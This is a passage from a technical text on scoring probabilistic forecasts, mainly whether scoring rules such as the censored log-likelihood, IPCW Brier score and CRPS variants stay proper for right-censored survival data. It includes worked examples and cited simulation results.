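The perfectly correlated forecast has correct intervals at every visit but greatly overstates simultaneous coverage. This error raises the energy score by only 11%, compared with 45% for the bias. It nearly triples the variogram score, but so does a standard deviation that is too large, and the bias leaves that score unchanged. An analyst who cares about dependence should therefore report both scores, along with simultaneous coverage.

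When a trajectory has several variables, both scores also combine numbers measured on different scales. In the Alzheimer's model, brain volumes in cubic millimetres would outweigh a test with a range of a few dozen points, so the analyst should standardise the variables first.

### Reading a score alongside coverage and width

The best possible interval score depends on how variable the outcomes are, so the score, unlike coverage, has no target value that a correct model should reach. Correct intervals score 8.25 at the clinic and 10.73 at a hospital where 80% of patients are unstable. The hospital score is worse than the shared interval's 10.53 at the original clinic. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same cases, and a low score is hard to interpret without a reference such as the best single interval or a simple baseline.

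Reporting coverage and average width next to the score makes the score easier to interpret. If two models have similar scores, coverage shows whether one of them is overconfident, as it did for the random walk and exponential smoothing. If coverage and width both look good but the score is poor, the misses must be large, as they were for the conformal network on the Facebook data. Karami and colleagues recommend reporting all three for epidemic forecasts, with the WIS as the main score.

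The score should suit the decision. A hospital that keeps enough beds for the upper end of a 95% interval should use coverage and pinball loss at the 97.5% quantile rather than a WIS that mostly reflects the middle of the distribution. To compare models, it should calculate the margin of error from their score differences on the same cases, resampling by patient or period if errors are correlated. All of these scores require the actual outcome, so for censored patients they need the adjustments in the next section.

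## Scoring survival forecasts with censored outcomes

Dropping the censored patients and scoring only the observed deaths can make a proper score improper. Suppose again that survival and censoring times are independent and exponential, each with a mean of 12 months. Late deaths are more likely to be censored than early ones, so the observed deaths occur at a mean of only 6 months. With time in years, an exponential forecast with that mean has an expected logarithmic score of 0.31, which is better than the correct forecast's 0.50 because lower scores are better.

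For censored data, a score is proper if its expected value over both survival and censoring times is best when the forecast is the true survival distribution. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) examined which of the usual scores meet this definition.

### The censored log-likelihood

The logarithmic score has a simple extension to censored data:

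−Δ log f(O | x) − (1 − Δ) log S(O | x).

Here O is the time of death or censoring, whichever came first, Δ is 1 for an observed death and 0 for a censored patient, and f and S are the predicted density and survival function. A patient who dies at six months scores 0.50 under the correct forecast and 0.31 under the forecast with a 6-month mean. A patient censored at six months scores 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. The pessimistic forecast's score is therefore better by 0.19 for the death but worse by 0.50 for the censored patient.

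Rindt and colleagues prove that this score is proper if censoring is independent of survival given the covariates. Their proof starts with a fixed censoring time c. The expected difference in score between a wrong forecast and the true one has two parts, one for errors in the predicted probability of death by c and one for errors in the timing of deaths before c. Each part is a multiple of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. A wrong forecast therefore can't have a better expected score than the true one for any c, or on average over censoring times. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the censoring distribution, because the score doesn't contain it.

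The score needs a density, but many survival models predict a curve that falls in steps. Analysts usually handle this by dividing time into intervals and using the predicted probability of death in each. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, shows that the exact score then depends on the true probability that a patient censored partway through an interval dies later in the same interval. If the intervals are narrow, this probability is usually close to zero and the analyst can ignore it. Yanagisawa's experiments suggest using more than 16 intervals.

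The choice of intervals also affects the size of the score. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) reports that a random survival forest on simulated data scored 3.07 with 758 time points and 2.50 with 16. The ranking of models hardly changed when they all used the same time points.

### The Brier score with censoring weights

The Brier score at time t is the squared error of S(t | x) as a prediction of whether the patient is still alive then. The usual version for censored data applies inverse probability of censoring weights (IPCW):

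BS(t) = S(t | x)² × 1{O ≤ t, Δ = 1} / G(O | x) + (1 − S(t | x))² × 1{O > t} / G(t | x),

where G is the probability of remaining uncensored. Patients censored before t contribute nothing, and the weights on the others make up for them. If G is right, the expected score is

[S(t | x) − S*(t | x)]² + S*(t | x)[1 − S*(t | x)],

where S* is the true survival function. The second part is the same for every forecast, so the true probability has the best expected score. The integrated Brier score is the average of BS(t) over a range of times.

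Software usually estimates G with one Kaplan–Meier curve for everyone. Rindt and colleagues prove that the score is then proper if censoring doesn't depend on the covariates, but not in general. In their counterexample, two groups of patients both have exponential survival with a mean of 10. One group has censoring times with a mean of 1, and the other has no censoring. A false forecast gives the censored group a mean survival of 4.

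| Score (lower is better) | True forecast | False forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IPCW Brier score at time 4 | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Brier score | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Censored log-likelihood | 1.795 | 1.820 |

The paper's appendix puts 10% of patients in the uncensored group, but the published scores match two groups of equal size. At time 4, the pooled probability of remaining uncensored is 51%, but in the censored group it is only 2%. The few survivors still under observation in that group get a weight of about 2 when they should get 55, so the early deaths outweigh them. With these weights, the prediction that scores best for the group at time 4 is 17% survival, although the true figure is 67%.

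Estimating G from the covariates corrects this error but can introduce another. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, studied customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, up to a fixed closing date. They compared a survival model with a classifier that left out customers censored before each time point, which biased it towards predicting cancellation. With Kaplan–Meier weights, the classifier had better Brier scores than the survival model at later times. With weights based on the covariates, the survival model generally scored better, except at the latest times.

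Kvamme and Borgan explain that covariates can reveal when a customer's follow-up will end. If they do, a flexible model's estimate of G will be close to 1 before that time and close to 0 after it. For a customer who joined two years before the closing date, the score at three years then counts only a cancellation in the first two years, so the prediction that scores best is a 0% chance of still subscribing. Their administrative Brier score avoids this by leaving out everyone whose possible follow-up is shorter than t, including those who had already cancelled. It doesn't use G, but the analyst must know every customer's censoring time.

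Zobolas and colleagues argue that the IPCW Brier score favours survival probabilities that are too low if some people would have neither an event nor a censoring time. But their formula for the expected score leaves those people out. In a real study, the closing date censors them and they count as alive at every earlier time, and including them in the formula removes the bias.

Simulations by Zobolas and colleagues show that the integrated Brier score can be unreliable in small samples. In each simulation, they compared 1,000 true forecasts with wrong ones. With 10 test cases per comparison, the wrong forecasts scored significantly better in 4.3% of simulations. This never happened with 250 or more test cases, or with the censored log-likelihood at any sample size. They recommend ending the integral at about the 80th percentile of follow-up, before the weights become large.

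### The Survival-CRPS

Avati and colleagues proposed a version of the CRPS that uses no weights:

∫₀^O F(s | x)² ds + Δ ∫_O^∞ (1 − F(s | x))² ds,

where F is the predicted cumulative distribution. The first integral penalises probability placed before the last observation. The second penalises probability placed after an observed death.

They argued that this score was proper, but Rindt and colleagues show that it isn't. Suppose a study follows everyone for exactly two years. Beyond two years, only the second integral remains, and it is smallest if the predicted survival probability there is zero. The forecast with the best score therefore predicts that everyone dies by two years, even if many patients live longer. In a simulation where mean survival was close to 90 and mean censoring time was 10, a forecast with a mean of 25 scored better (1.65) than the true forecast (3.88).

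### Weights taken from the forecast

Instead of leaving a censored patient out, an analyst can divide the patient between the possible outcomes. For a patient censored before time t, the Brier score becomes

w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p²,

where p is the predicted probability of death by t, and w is the true probability that someone alive at the censoring time dies by t. Stephen Portnoy extended the pinball loss in this way in 2003, and Yanagisawa does the same for the logarithmic score, the Brier score and the ranked probability score (a version of the CRPS for a grid of times). Yanagisawa proves that all four extensions are proper if the weights come from the true survival distribution.

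The forecast is meant to estimate that distribution, so the analyst doesn't have the correct weights. During training, Yanagisawa repeatedly recalculates the weights from the model's current forecast. For evaluation, Yanagisawa accepts only the logarithmic score with the weights set to zero, which is the censored log-likelihood on a grid.

Using a forecast's own probabilities as weights can make a wrong forecast score better than the true one. For a patient censored at time zero, w equals p, and the score becomes

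p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This score is best, at zero, for a prediction of 0% or 100% and worst for 50%. In the exponential example, the true probability of death within a year is 63%. Predicting 63% scores 0.23 for such a patient, while predicting certain death scores zero.

### Censoring the forecast

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, build scores whose weights depend only on the censoring. Their construction has three steps:

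1. Take a censoring time c and apply it to the forecast, so that all the predicted probability after c becomes the probability of a single outcome, "still alive at c".
2. Score this censored forecast against the censored observation with an ordinary proper score.
3. Average the result over all values of c that are compatible with the observation.

For a censored patient, c is known and step 3 changes nothing. For a patient who died at O, the analyst usually knows only that c would have been O or later, so the average uses the distribution of censoring times from O onwards.

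With the logarithmic score, the result is the censored log-likelihood, because the density at an observed death doesn't depend on c. With the Brier score, it is the IPCW Brier score multiplied by G(t | x), which doesn't change the best forecast. With the CRPS, it is

∫₀^O F(s | x)² ds + Δ ∫_O^∞ [G(s | x) / G(O | x)] (1 − F(s | x))² ds.

As before, O is the time of death or censoring, Δ is 1 for an observed death and 0 otherwise, F(s | x) is the predicted probability of death by time s for a patient with covariates x, and G(s | x) is the probability of remaining uncensored until s. The ratio G(s | x)/G(O | x) is the chance that follow-up would have continued to s, given that it lasted until O. The Survival-CRPS sets this ratio to 1, as if there were no censoring after an observed death.

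In the exponential example, the correct forecast is F(s) = 1 − e^(−s) and G(s) = e^(−s), with time in years. If a patient is censored at six months, only the first integral counts:

∫₀^0.5 (1 − e^(−s))² ds = 0.029.

If a patient dies at six months, the second integral adds

∫_0.5^∞ e^(−(s − 0.5)) e^(−2s) ds = e^(−1)/3 = 0.123,

for a total of 0.152. The forecast with a 6-month mean scores 0.084 for the censored patient and 0.111 for the one who died. Averaged over the two patients, the correct forecast is better, with 0.090 compared with 0.098. The Survival-CRPS reverses the order, with 0.121 for the correct forecast and 0.101 for the pessimistic one.

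The table gives expected scores for four exponential forecasts, using the correct G where a score needs it.

| Score | Mean 6 months | Mean 9 months | Mean 12 months (correct) | Mean 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, observed deaths only | 0.307 | 0.379 | 0.500 | 0.943 |
| Censored log-likelihood | 0.653 | 0.523 | 0.500 | 0.597 |
| IPCW Brier score at one year | 0.287 | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.289 |
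| Survival-CRPS | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.208 | 0.367 |
| Censored CRPS | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.167 | 0.200 |

Jonkers and colleagues prove that the construction keeps any proper score proper if G is correct and censoring is independent of survival given the covariates. For each c, the true forecast has the best expected score after censoring, so it also has the best average over all c.

The method also works for several events per patient. Jonkers and colleagues forecast two signs of acute kidney injury in intensive care, one based on blood creatinine and the other on urine output. The records showed when each patient left intensive care, so step 3 was unnecessary. A neural network trained with a censored version of the energy score got 30.9 on that score, compared with 43.4 for the same network trained as if censoring times were event times. The first network had an advantage in this comparison because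 it was trained on the score used in the test. The gap was smaller on the Brier score for whether either sign appeared within 24 hours, with 0.071 for the first network and 0.081 for the second.

### A test with known distributions

Jonkers and colleagues also compared their scores with the ones Yanagisawa analysed, using simulated data for which they knew the true distribution. They used 1,000 test cases and four kinds of censoring:

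- **Fixed:** censoring at the same time for everyone, with 50.0% of events observed.
- **Random:** censoring times spread evenly over a range, with 79.7% observed.
- **Covariate-dependent:** censoring times that depend on the covariates, with 48.6% observed.
- **Stress test:** half the events fall in one short middle interval and half in the last interval. About 60% of cases are censored just before the middle interval, and 39.5% of events are observed.

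The first three settings compared the true forecast with four wrong ones, such as one that made all survival times 28% too long. In the stress test, the four wrong forecasts put at most 5% of the probability in the middle interval and nearly all the rest in the last one. The table shows the true forecast's rank among the five.

| Score | Fixed | Random | Covariate-dependent | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
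| Logarithmic, own weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brier over all intervals, own weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Brier at chosen times, own weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pinball, own weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranked probability, own weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Log-likelihood, CRPS, pinball and Brier by censoring the forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the scores Yanagisawa analysed ranked the true forecast first when the weights came from the true distribution, so the errors came from using weights based on the forecast itself. In the stress test, a wrong forecast put most of its probability in the last interval and assigned most censored cases there too. Its ranked probability score was 4.60, better than the true forecast's 6.25, since lower is better. The censored CRPS was 1.02 for the true forecast and 1.70 for the best wrong one.

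Some other differences were tiny. With fixed censoring, for example, the censored CRPS was 0.1129 for the true forecast and 0.1133 for the best wrong one. Each setting had only one test sample, so a new sample could change rankings that close. When the ranked probability score favored a wrong forecast, the gap was much larger. Under fixed censoring, it gave a wrong forecast a better score (1.47) than the true one (1.68).

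### Wrong censoring models and limited follow-up

Except for the log-likelihood, the scores built by censoring the forecast need an estimate of G when the analyst doesn't know all the censoring times. In the exponential example, if the analyst assumes censoring is half as frequent as it really is, the exponential forecast with the best expected censored CRPS has a mean of about 10 months instead of 12. If the analyst assumes it is one and a half times as frequent, the best mean is about 14 months.

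Jonkers and colleagues repeated the covariate-dependent simulation with censoring models that ignored the covariates. The true forecast still ranked first with Kaplan–Meier weights. With a Weibull model, the Brier score on the grid was slightly better for a forecast whose upper tail was too heavy, at 0.1273 compared with 0.1279. Jonkers and colleagues recommend estimating G on separate data or by cross-fitting, and using the same estimate for every forecast. A wrong estimate can still change the ranking, but no forecast can get a better score through different weights.

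No score can test the part of the distribution beyond the longest possible follow-up. If the study in the exponential example closes after two years, two forecasts that agree up to then get the same censored log-likelihood and censored CRPS for every patient. This is true even if one predicts that the remaining patients will die in the third year and the other predicts that they will live for decades. Jonkers and colleagues point out that estimates of five-year risk and mean survival from such a study both depend on extrapolation.

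The true distribution may also fail to get the best expected score if censoring depends on survival in ways the covariates don't explain.

### The case against relying on the concordance index

Many studies avoid scoring probabilities and report only the concordance index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this often fails to test what the study set out to predict.

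Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used metrics that didn't fully match their aims and censoring assumptions. This figure includes papers that partially met the criteria, and it combines choosing the wrong metric with failing to justify or correct for censoring assumptions. It doesn't mean that 72% of the papers reached wrong conclusions.

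A false forecast can have higher concordance than the true one. Rindt and colleagues simulated two groups whose deaths fell in alternating periods, so that only one group was at risk at any time. They constructed false survival curves that crossed repeatedly, always giving the group currently at risk the lower survival probability. A version of concordance that compares survival probabilities at each time of death was 0.749 for the false curves and 0.541 for the true ones. The censored log-likelihood score, for which lower is better, was 11.0 for the false curves and 1.4 for the true ones.

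Training for concordance can also worsen the predicted probabilities. The neural network DeepHit adds a ranking term to the log-likelihood. When Yanagisawa raised the weight of that term from 0 to 10 on data from 9,104 seriously ill hospital patients, the logarithmic score worsened from 1.83 to 2.37 and the D-calibration error almost tripled.

Lillelund and colleagues argue that censoring can bias standard metrics more for some models than for others, especially if the models make different assumptions about censoring. Defenders of these metrics say that any such bias affects all models alike and that the metrics make new results comparable with old ones. In Lillelund and colleagues' simulation, stronger dependence between survival and censoring worsened a Cox model's true integrated Brier score from 0.090 to 0.245. The estimates from censored test data became increasingly biased, and some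 could improve even as the model got worse.

Lillelund and colleagues still consider concordance the right main metric when the aim is to rank patients, for instance to decide who gets a scarce treatment first. For a new general-purpose method, they recommend at least one measure each of discrimination, prediction error and calibration. A model that gives everyone the population's survival curve can pass D-calibration, but its concordance is 0.5, no better than chance. A model that doubles every survival time fails calibration, even though its concordance can be excellent. A proper score penalises both faults but doesn't show which one a model has.

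Researchers disagree about which proper score to add. Lillelund and colleagues rank the log-likelihood as the least interpretable of the seven metrics they compare and say it is rarely a final evaluation metric. The integrated Brier score is somewhat easier to interpret, but it depends on the censoring model. An analyst who reports both scores can check whether they rank the models in the same order and, if they don't, recalculate the Brier score with covariate-based weights.
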